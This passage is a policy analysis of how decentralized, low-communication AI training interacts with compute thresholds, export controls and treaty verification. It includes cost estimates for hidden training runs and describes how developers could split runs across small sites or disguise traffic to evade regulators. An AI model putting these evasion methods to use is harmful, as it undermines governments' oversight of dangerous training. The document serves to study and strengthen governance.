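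Seferis and Fist argue these points without having run the method on real or simulated records. They accept false alarms because they expect only a few companies to attract inspections. That is reasonable for a threshold of 1e26 FLOP, where the speed limit would be about 1e18 FLOP a second, or 3,600 H100s at 30 percent of peak speed. For a threshold of 1e24, as in the proposed treaty, the same rule would flag any customer using about 36 or more H100s, which must include many ordinary businesses and research groups.

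The main weakness of detecting a run from its network traffic is that low-communication training reduces that traffic. Seferis and Fist expect a regulator to notice the exchanges between jobs even if developers cut them a thousandfold, and they expect the exchanges to come at regular intervals. The experiments they cite used models of up to about a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since cut uploads about 4,400-fold. By its developers' figures, each contributor would have uploaded about 11 terabytes over the whole run. A provider could easily record that amount, but a threshold low enough to flag it would presumably also flag customers who are only moving large files. Kryś and colleagues add that developers could probably obscure the regular timing of the exchanges.

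Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if separate jobs could train while exchanging almost no data, especially if each job could also be small. The method also depends on providers in different countries sharing records, and Kryś and colleagues think identity checks and monitoring are progressing too slowly. Developers who own their hardware would not appear in those records.

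### Company sites

A verifier should be able to find the large data centers of a known company. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in a public catalog updated in September 2026, uses satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and draws 237 megawatts. That is about 24 times the power draw below which satellite detection seems to become unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements.

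Epoch AI is much less certain about who uses the chips, and its catalog marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as "speculative". Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometers of one another as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. The catalog's sites hold only about 15 percent of the world's leading AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

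If a company reports its sites and runs honestly, the regulator mainly has to check its figures. If it reports two sites but not that they trained one model together, an inspector would need its training logs, detailed traffic records or a cooperative employee to find out.

### Open networks

An open network is easy to discover because it has to attract contributors. An inspector could join such a network like anyone else, learn the size of the model, and estimate the training compute from the amount of text processed.

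The machines are harder to locate. Avraham and colleagues could count would-be contributors to Pluralis-8B only by internet address, and an address does not reliably identify an owner. Satellites and utility records would be little help in finding gaming computers in people's homes. A regulator who knew a lot about the run might still know very little about who was supplying the chips. A network that admitted only invited members and published nothing would amount to a hidden run.

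### A hidden run

Rahman's simulation concerns a developer who buys hardware, keeps every site below the size that any law or proposal would require the owner to register, and doesn't report the run. The sites communicate at ordinary home internet speeds, and training takes up to about two years. Rahman looked for the cheapest hardware that could pass three thresholds:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Hardware cost | Equivalent compute in one well-planned centralized run |
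|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | Proposed treaty | $1.6 million | 1.3e24 |
| 1e25 | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4e24 |
| 1e26 | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1e25 |

The last column comes from two corrections:

quality-adjusted compute = operations performed × η × χ

The factor η accounts for the losses of distributed training, such as replicas drifting apart. The factor χ accounts for training a smaller model on more text than would be ideal, which the developer has to do because each site has limited memory. Rahman estimates that the largest run would train its model about 51 times as long as a balanced design would.

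A run that passes a legal threshold can therefore still produce a weaker model than those regulators had in mind. The third run costs 124 times as much as the second but provides only about three times the quality-adjusted compute. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get the equivalent of 2.1e25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The largest runs of 2025 used about 24 times as much. Better training methods would make the new model stronger than GPT-4, but the leading companies have those methods too. Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could produce models "as capable as current frontier models" doesn't fit these figures.

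If regulators counted every operation performed, the thresholds would be even easier to pass than the table suggests, because Rahman defines the targets after subtracting the losses of distributed training. The $31 million run performs about 2.7e25 operations in total, so it would pass 1e25 well before the halfway point.

The costs are uncertain because Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The simulated runs have 10 to 300 times as many parameters and up to 250 times as many replicas. The smallest run is the most believable because it needs less than three times the compute of Covenant-72B and has too few replicas for drift to cause much loss. The 1e25 run needs about 20 times Covenant-72B's compute, and the 1e26 run needs about 200 times.

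Rahman describes the extrapolations as mostly pessimistic and names several assumptions that favor the developer. The largest run would need tens of trillions of distinct tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. The simulation also assumes that every site finishes each round on time. More cautious assumptions about compressing activations would cut the quality-adjusted compute of very large runs by about half. Errors in the formula that relates compute to quality could shift the results in either direction.

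The two-year duration matters for detection. The costs in the table are for the cheapest hardware that reaches each threshold in about two years, and a developer who bought only that much would have to keep the run secret for the whole period. Rahman writes that even six-month runs would exceed the thresholds by wide margins, but the hardware in the table would do only a quarter of the work in that time. To finish in six months, a developer would have to buy at least four times as much.

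The largest of the three runs would be the easiest to detect. Many companies and universities could spend $1.6 million on computers without attracting attention. The $31 million run would use less than a tenth of a percent of the roughly one million chips without a known owner, so sales records would have to be nearly complete to expose it. The $3.8 billion run would use about 8 percent of those chips and a large workforce. Rahman thinks a private buyer in a market economy could not hide purchases of that size, though a government might.

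Rahman expects that inspecting a single site could produce evidence that exposes the run's other sites, but cautions that a regulator might be unable to prove that the site belonged to a larger run.

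## Do existing laws reach a run split among sites, owners or countries?

A compute threshold can apply to a model or to a cluster. A model threshold counts all the operations used to train a model, wherever the chips are. A cluster threshold measures how fast a group of connected chips could compute, whatever they are used for. A developer can lawfully avoid a cluster threshold by dividing a run among sites that each fall below it. Dividing the run doesn't change the model's total operations, so a model threshold still applies, and the developer can escape it only if the violation goes undetected.

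The laws in the EU, California and New York use model thresholds. The United States also had a federal cluster threshold until January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Does splitting a run avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 FLOP per model | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Only if undetected |
| California's SB 53 | 1e26 FLOP per model | Enacted in 2025 | Only if undetected |
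| New York's RAISE Act | 1e26 FLOP per model | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Only if undetected |
| Executive Order 14110, models | 1e26 FLOP per model | Revoked | Only if undetected |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 1e20 FLOP a second in one data center, links above 100 Gbps | Revoked | Yes |
| Commerce Department proposal, clusters | 1e20 FLOP a second, links above 300 Gbps | Not finalized | Yes, if the links between sites are slow |

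According to Rahman's summary, SB 53 requires developers above the threshold to be transparent and report incidents, forbids them from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and sets penalties of up to $1 million.

### How the EU adds up compute

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its provider, the Act's term for the responsible developer, must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Several of the rules matter for split runs:

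- When a developer averages or merges several sets of weights, the compute behind all of them counts. DiLoCo averages the replicas' changes after every round, so eight sites that each spend 2e24 FLOP have together trained a model with 1.6e25.
- Compute spent on generating private training data counts, even for data the developer throws away. Someone who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100.
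- Compute spent on generating publicly accessible data doesn't have to count, since it may be impossible to tell from other public data.
- An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers.

The rule on private data appears to cover the rollouts that outside contributors generate in reinforcement learning, including the ones the trainer rejects. But a network that published its rollouts before training on them could argue that the exception for public data excludes most of its compute from the total.

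The Commission doesn't address rejected updates in pre-training. Counting Covenant-72B's unused updates, about 31 percent of submissions, would raise its total from 4.8e23 to roughly 6.9e23 FLOP. Both figures are far below 1e25 but exceed 1e23, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that can generate language as a general-purpose model. Providers of these models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data.

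Providers may estimate the total from the number, speed, running time and utilization of their chips, or with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The formula is easier for an open network because it doesn't require knowing who supplied the hardware. Providers must make the estimate before pre-training starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 1e25. The organizer of an open network can't know how many machines will join, but usually decides the size of the model and the amount of training text in advance.

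### The revoked US cluster test

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report models trained with more than 1e26 operations, or 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report the location and total computing power of large clusters. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, had connections above 100 Gbps, and could in theory perform 1e20 operations a second, the rated speed of about 101,000 H100s.

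If a company had spread those chips evenly over ten sites, the chips would have performed 1e26 operations in about 39 days at 30 percent of their rated speed, ignoring the losses of distributed training. The company would have had to report the model but none of the sites.

The order used both thresholds together when it told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. Until the department set its own definition, a run counted only if it needed more than 1e26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the cluster test. A run divided between data centers below the cluster limit would have fallen outside the definition, however many operations it needed in total.

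In September 2024 the department proposed a different cluster test (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal dropped the words about a single data center and raised the minimum connection speed to 300 Gbps. Two distant sites might then have counted as one cluster if the link between them was fast enough, though the draft still required "data center networking", and a company could have disputed whether long-distance fiber qualified. DriveNets' 111.2 Tbps link is well over the minimum, but Core Automation used a 25 Gbps link, far below it, and low-communication training can work over even slower links.

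The rule was still a draft in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The order it was meant to carry out was revoked two months later.

### A company with sites in two countries

Suppose a US company trains one model in Ohio and France, performing 6e25 FLOP at each site. The company is clearly the responsible developer. Its total of 1.2e26 FLOP exceeds California's threshold, although neither site's share does, and is 12 times the EU threshold.

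EU duties depend on where the company offers the model, not where it trains it. The European Commission applies them to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and a provider from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there. If the company never offered the model in the EU, running half of the training at the French site would not by itself make it a provider under the Act. The Commission also counts internal use as putting a model on the market if the company needs the model to provide a product or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU.

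The US proposal followed the owner instead. It covered US companies and their foreign branches, but its definition did not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

Neither approach leaves a gap if the company reports honestly. Its figures are hard to check, though, because French officials can inspect the site in France but would need the company or the US government to give them information about the site in Ohio.

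### A network run by a company

A startup might write the software, choose the data and release the model while several hundred people lend it their machines. In a similar example, the European Commission concludes that the coordinator is usually the provider, though the group itself might be, depending on the case. The Act also defines a provider partly as whoever puts the model on the market under its own name. By either test, Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Pluralis appear to be the providers of their models, rather than the people who lent them graphics cards.

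Kryś and colleagues distinguish two forms of central control that could help a regulator find the coordinator. Control is algorithmic if one server synchronizes the model, and operational if one organization assigns the work and monitors the machines. In Covenant-72B, the two forms pointed to different parties, because Covenant AI designed the system while the validator with the largest stake kept the official copy of the model. Bittensor doesn't require one party to do both.

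A coordinator might be easy to identify and still unable to comply. Above 1e25 FLOP, it would have to protect the weights and, where appropriate, the physical infrastructure, which belongs to strangers. The Commission regards a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, as an incident that the provider must report. A data-parallel network gives every contributor all the weights, so it is hard to see how it could meet these requirements. Dividing the model among contributors would help, but a coordinator that kept a full copy would still have to secure it.

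Providers of free and open-source models trained with less than 1e25 FLOP don't have to draw up technical documentation or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Long's Protocol Learning would not qualify for the exemption because it hides the weights and charges for access.

### A network without a coordinator

Nobody has yet trained a model on a network where the participants coordinate everything among themselves. The AI Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or "other body", so the Commission could try to treat such a network as a single provider. The Commission would still need someone to answer its questions and pay any fine, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

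Regulators would most likely target people who did something identifiable, such as launching the run or uploading the finished model. According to the European Commission, a developer who uploads a model to an online repository is the provider, and the repository's owner is not. If the original developers have clearly ruled out use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. This gives regulators a company to contact, but only after training, when that company can no longer influence how the network trained the model.

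A network that gave its model away might also argue that the Act doesn't apply, because putting a model on the market requires a commercial activity. Giving the model away doesn't settle whether the activity is commercial, since the Act covers free models too.

The rules on modifying models create another difficulty. Someone who modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute spent on the original. Suppose three unconnected groups improve a model one after another, and each adds a quarter to the compute spent so far:

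- Original model: 6e24 FLOP
- After the first group: 7.5e24
- After the second group: 9.4e24
- After the third group: 1.2e25

The model has passed 1e25, but no group has added a third. None of them would be a provider under a literal reading of the guidance. But the Commission calls the one-third rule indicative, and could decide that groups using the same network were acting together.

US regulators would have faced the same problem. The draft in the Federal Register defined a company as any organized group of persons, which might have included such a network. But the department would still have had to find a member to send its questions to.

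### Ball's case against thresholds

Dean Ball argues in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, that split runs are one of several reasons why thresholds won't last. As computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers small companies. If legislators raise the threshold to exempt those companies, it misses dangerous models, because developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. Ball notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Reasoning models add to the problem because they use extra compute after training to improve their answers.

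Ball's argument about split runs concerns "know your customer" rules. Checking every customer would burden data centers, so the proposals he discusses exempt small customers, with size measured by compute. Ball thinks anyone who wants to avoid the checks can see from this exemption how to do it, by dividing the run into three or four pieces, or perhaps many more, and staying below the limit at each facility.

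This is a strong objection to limits that apply separately at each facility, but a weaker one to model thresholds, which count all the pieces of a run. Ball himself accepts thresholds as a rough way to identify the models that the four largest AI companies will train over the next few years, and he isn't very worried that a leading company would hide a run. Writing shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI bill, he also doubted that developers could split a run among data centers with different owners. Developers have since done so to train Covenant-72B, using one twentieth of the compute set by the EU threshold.

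The large companies would gain little from splitting a run to avoid the law, because they sell their models openly and a regulator who suspects a false estimate can ask for information. For a developer determined to hide, the penalties may matter less than the cost of the hardware. California's $1 million maximum is negligible compared with the $3.8 billion of hardware in Rahman's hidden run above 1e26 FLOP. The EU's €15 million penalty is about half the cost of the run above 1e25 FLOP, but the Act might not apply if the developer never offered the model in the EU.

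Ball's point about efficiency is harder to answer, and it would hold even if every developer trained its models in a single building. EU law partly addresses it by letting the Commission change the threshold or apply the stricter rules to a model below 1e25 because of its capabilities or impact.

### Export controls

Export controls restrict which hardware a country can buy, so they don't depend on anyone reporting a run or on who counts as the developer. Low-communication training weakens controls on the networking equipment that joins clusters, because replicas can train over slow links. It may also let a country carry out a large run by combining chips from several sites that are each too small for one. Ball notes that export controls give Chinese developers an extra reason to work on low-communication training.

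However, Kryś and colleagues expect chip controls to remain relevant, because low-communication training doesn't reduce the number of chips that an advanced model needs and can even increase it. Rahman estimates that reaching the equivalent of 1e25 FLOP over 100 Mbps connections costs about three times as much as in a single cluster.

Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also focus on the networking equipment inside a node and the speed of a chip's memory. Low-communication training still depends on fast links within each replica. Fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

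Rahman's simulations suggest that memory size also matters. A developer limited to small sites often does best with the 80-gigabyte A100, a cheap, widely available older chip with a lot of memory for its speed. New export controls would not affect the A100s that buyers already own.

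## Which countermeasures have been proposed, and would they work?

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. Aaron Scher and three colleagues there wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It sorts training runs by size:

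- **Above 1e24 FLOP:** banned.
- **Between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP:** allowed only if US and Chinese inspectors approve the code and data in person at the training site.
- **Below 1e22 FLOP:** unrestricted.

Covenant-72B, at 4.8e23 FLOP, would have needed inspectors' approval at a "site" that consisted of about 17 contributors' servers.

The treaty would also require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data center, but could still use them remotely.

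Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 because that many H100s would need about a week to perform 1e22 FLOP and two years to perform 1e24. This assumes that each site works alone. Ten such sites training one model would reach 1e24 FLOP in about ten weeks, ignoring the losses of distributed training. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if their owner has "networked" them "to perform workloads together", wherever they are. A developer who split a run among ten small sites would break the treaty, but inspectors would have to detect the violation.

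The draft treaty would also restrict research, including work on decentralized training methods that could enable dangerous AI development outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, a treaty without research limits would have to lower its 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after the second to provide the same protection.

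A research ban would come too late to stop DiLoCo, SparseLoCo and other methods already published, so it could only slow further improvements. Governments also have a poor record of controlling published ideas, as the attempt to restrict RSA encryption showed. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and create openings for authoritarian abuse, and that no government is ready to sign it.

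### Six layers of verification

A treaty needs some way to catch cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, mostly at the research organization RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent "layers" for checking compliance with rules on AI.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they compute | Unsolved technical problems, and owners may have to replace older chips |
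| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters show how much computing took place, and inspectors rerun samples of the declared work | Needs a separate, trusted cluster for the checks |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
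| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Taps and sensors work only where an inspector can install them, so they could reveal undeclared training at a known data center but not at a hidden one. Security features are built into the chip and could in principle help anywhere, once most chips have them. Until then, finding hidden collections of chips depends mainly on the last three layers, which governments could use with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect determined cheats to get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially.

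Their analysis covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. The cheapest hidden run that Rahman simulated would exceed the treaty's limit of 1e24 FLOP with 32 chips.

### Rahman's ratings

Rahman, also at MIRI, rated how well six measures would work against developers who split a training run to avoid detection. The ratings are judgments rather than test results, and they assume that a government has managed to introduce each measure.

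| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
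| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

### Registries and controls built into chips

A chip registry records who owns each chip and where it is. Under the draft treaty, governments would list the type, location and serial number of chips in covered clusters, update the list every 90 days, and announce transfers two weeks ahead. Rahman considers a registry especially useful against split runs because they need more chips than the same run in a single cluster. A private group would have to buy its chips from someone who reports the sale. A state could smuggle chips or make its own, which helps explain the lower rating.

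A registry is more useful if chips can prove where they are. In one proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away.

Rahman expects regulators to find hidden sites this way. But the delay alone narrows a chip's location only to a region, and indirect cable routes make that region larger. The delay could show that a chip had left the country or that one buyer's chips were scattered over many regions, but it could hardly show which building they were in. Chips that stopped replying would also attract attention.

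Other proposals would restrict what the chip can do, through licenses that expire or a limit on fast links outside an approved group of chips. Such a limit seems unlikely to block the exchanges DiLoCo needs, although Rahman writes that it would do so directly. In Rahman's own simulations, a split run can need less than 40 Mbps per site, far below the speed of the links the limit targets. The updates could also leave through the server's ordinary processor and network card. The limit would do more to restrict the size of each site, since the chips that hold one replica still need fast links to each other. Companies that build large clusters for ordinary purposes would have to apply for approval.

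Under the treaty, inspectors could similarly require slow cables between chips at monitored sites, so that the chips can answer users' requests but not train models. Scher and colleagues base this measure on the training methods of 2025. Low-communication methods weaken the distinction between answering requests and training, because one eight-chip server can hold a replica of a fairly large model and synchronize with other replicas over a slow cable.

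All these controls are hard to apply to chips already in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design for counting operations that would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. But it cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that enough of the new chips would take four more years to spread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. H100s already have built-in counters, but these were designed for finding faults, and owners could tamper with them.

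Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could retrofit existing chips within one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Rahman is less optimistic, because many chips lack the firmware, or built-in software, that a retrofit would need. A developer could also combine old, unregistered chips with a smaller number of registered ones, since low-communication training can use different kinds of hardware together. New chips will soon outnumber the old ones, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

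### Registering clusters by memory

A limit on a cluster's speed alone leaves a loophole for chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s, so their owner would not have to register them. But they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s, so each site could hold a much larger model.

Rahman therefore proposes that owners register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in speed or memory. The largest model that fits on an unregistered site would fall from 240 billion to about 91 billion parameters. A developer could train the smaller model for much longer than is efficient, or divide a larger one among several sites and compress the activations sent between them. Rahman estimates that the developer would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and that a hidden run of 1e25 FLOP would cost roughly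 $46 million instead of $31 million. Rahman describes the treaty as counting only speed, but the treaty's definition of a covered cluster now includes the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit.

The estimate assumes an internet connection of 100 Mbps at each site. Rahman also worked out the cheapest hardware for 1e25 FLOP at other speeds, without the memory limit:

| Connection | Chips per site | Memory per site | Sites | Hardware cost |
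|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbps | 50 A100s | 4,000 GB | 168 | $119 million |
| 100 Mbps | 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | 34 | $31 million |
| 300 Mbps | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 23 | $19 million |
| 1 Gbps | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 16 | $13 million |

At 300 Mbps and above, the memory limit would add nothing to the cost because the cheapest sites already meet it. A developer facing the limit could pay for faster connections and spend less than half of the original $31 million. The model would be somewhat worse, equivalent to one trained with 5.7e24 FLOP in a single well-planned cluster instead of 6.4e24. The limit also wouldn't affect the cheapest hidden runs of 1e24 or 1e26 FLOP, because both use 16 H100s per site. Closing the loophole seems worthwhile, but the 50 percent increase applies to a narrow case.

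The burden on others is also likely to grow. Rahman argues that ordinary workstations and eight-chip servers fall well below the limit, which is true of servers with H100s. But by Rahman's figures for Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, eight of their chips are as fast as 18 H100s and have 1,536 gigabytes of memory. An eight-chip server of that generation would exceed both limits, so universities and companies that own just one would have to register it.

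### Why Rahman rejects caps on internet speed

The table also shows that limiting internet speeds could make the hidden run much more expensive. The run would cost about 90 times as much at 10 Mbps as at 100 Mbps. But a cap would have to apply to everyone, because a developer could place the sites among ordinary homes and regulators couldn't check every broadband customer. The average US connection downloads at 310 Mbps and uploads at 57 Mbps, so a cap low enough to matter would make everyone's internet much worse. Anyone with hundreds of thousands of dollars of hardware at each site could easily afford an exemption or a business line, and a state could exempt itself.

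Monitoring traffic has a different weakness. An observer can see little of encrypted data, and a developer could disguise even that. Rahman points out that a developer could vary the transfer speed, insert pauses, and route the data through intermediate servers, all without leaving the chips idle. He calls for more research but thinks developers have the advantage. Cloud companies are better placed than internet providers to monitor this, since they can see which of their customers' jobs exchange data and how many chips each job uses.

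### Customer checks by cloud providers

Know-your-customer rules could require cloud companies to track how much computing power customers use, as well as who they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version in which providers total each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. A run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 94 million H100-hours at 30 percent of rated speed, so a provider might start asking questions at 9 million.

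A private group could divide the run equally among a dozen providers in different countries and stay below the threshold at each. Detecting this would require the providers to share records, as Seferis and Fist propose. Checks on cloud customers would not affect a developer who buys the hardware, as in Rahman's scenario, and would have little effect on a state that uses its own cloud companies or rents through front companies. Customers would face more paperwork and lose some privacy, though a high threshold would spare most of them.

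### Rewards for whistleblowers

Whistleblower programs need no new technology and work with chips already in use. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. He reported in May 2026 that the US Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. He suggests extending the idea to unauthorized training runs.

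Rewards paid as a share of penalties only attract informers if the penalties are large. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, so an informer would get at most $300,000, perhaps too little for a well-paid engineer who expects never to work in the industry again.

The programs would also work best against the largest runs, since two or three trusted employees could look after the two sites of a smaller one, the 1e24 run. Rewards are less useful against a state because a foreign government can't protect an informer it can't reach. The draft treaty offers asylum to informers and their families, but it leaves out cash rewards because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

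### Short-notice inspections

Inspectors at a suspected site can see things that satellites and power meters can't detect. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. As a precedent, Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia allowed each other at nuclear sites.

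Inspectors first need to know where to look. The treaty allows up to 20 inspections per country each year, fewer than the 34 sites in Rahman's 1e25 run. One site might lead inspectors to the others, but 24 hours is enough time to erase a hard drive. Newer methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo also let a run continue after losing some of its sites, so Rahman recommends inspecting the whole suspected network at once.

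The voting rule is an even bigger weakness when the suspect is a state. Every inspection needs the agreement of all members of the treaty's Executive Council, at first the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A government doesn't need the treaty procedure to inspect a private group, since its police can get a search warrant. The burden on others would be low because few sites would ever receive a visit, although companies and armies would worry about inspectors seeing their secrets.

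### Financial intelligence

Rahman proposes tracing money instead of chips, by auditing organizations suspected of hiding hardware purchases, much as authorities pursue money laundering. He estimates that a hidden training run on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would need about $441 million of hardware, which a private company could hardly buy unnoticed. But a state can pay from secret budgets and buy through companies it controls, so foreign investigators would probably have to rely on spies or suppliers' records. Honest buyers would hardly notice the audits, which could use records that banks already keep.

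Several of these measures make the others more effective. A registry or memory limit that forces a developer to use more sites also means more purchases, more staff and more places to inspect. Private groups therefore have good reason to fear detection once a run costs tens of millions of dollars. The measures offer much less protection against a small run just above 1e24 FLOP or a government willing to spend billions.

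### Does controlling AI mean controlling all computing?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects to the whole approach in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025). He argues that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing, so a government could govern it only by controlling all distributed computing. If he is right, every measure above is either too narrow to work or would lead to supervising everyone's computers.

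Scher and colleagues concede part of this. They find no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their treaty measures a cluster's capacity regardless of how its owner uses it. They also expect that, if algorithms keep improving, consumer computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they propose stopping the research that would make such monitoring necessary.

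Mueller's argument is too strong for today's largest models, which need tens of thousands of specialized chips that only a few factories can make. Governments can track those chips without supervising laptops. The argument becomes more convincing as rules cover smaller clusters. A rule for clusters of 100,000 chips affects a handful of companies, whereas the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents already covers single servers. Low-communication training pushes regulators toward lower limits, because any exempt site could be part of a larger run.

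### Measures that do not depend on finding the run

Governments could also accept that they will fail to detect some training runs, and instead regulate the companies that build AI, regulate how people use models, or prepare society for the spread of dangerous capabilities.

**Rules on companies.** Legal duties can apply to a developer's whole business instead of a particular model or cluster. California's SB 53 already does this in part by reserving some duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company can't escape such a rule by splitting a run among its sites. Inspectors could also work inside the company, as the draft treaty's "embedded auditors" would, and talk to the people who know what it is training. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, few enough for inspectors to keep in touch with. But rules on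 large companies don't cover a startup that coordinates other people's machines, and a developer who has decided to hide a run is unlikely to volunteer for an audit.

One proposed countermeasure is to regulate how models are used. Most people reach a model through a company that runs it, and that company can check customers, watch for misuse and block requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 such measures and finds that 15 rely on technology major providers already use, but that none is adequate against a state that runs its own model. Users who can retrain a model can also remove its built-in safeguards, though checks by the platform that hosts it may still work.

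How well rules on use would work for a model trained in a decentralized way depends a lot on who holds the weights. Anyone can download Covenant-72B and run it on private hardware, outside any provider's control. Such rules would work better for a model that no contributor can copy, if the network running it has an operator who can enforce them. Supervising individual requests also intrudes more on users' privacy than supervising a few large training runs.

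**Preparing society.** Governments could fix vulnerable software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and plan for attacks that use AI. These defenses work no matter who trained a model or where, even if nobody detects the training run. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper to carry out than to prevent. Even where defense wins in the end, attackers may have the advantage for a while. Superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for.

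Their reply is strongest for a model more capable than any the defenders have. The split training runs that private groups seem able to afford would produce weaker models than the leading companies already have, which should give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before those capabilities spread. How much time they would have is uncertain, and extra time would help little against a threat that has no good defense.
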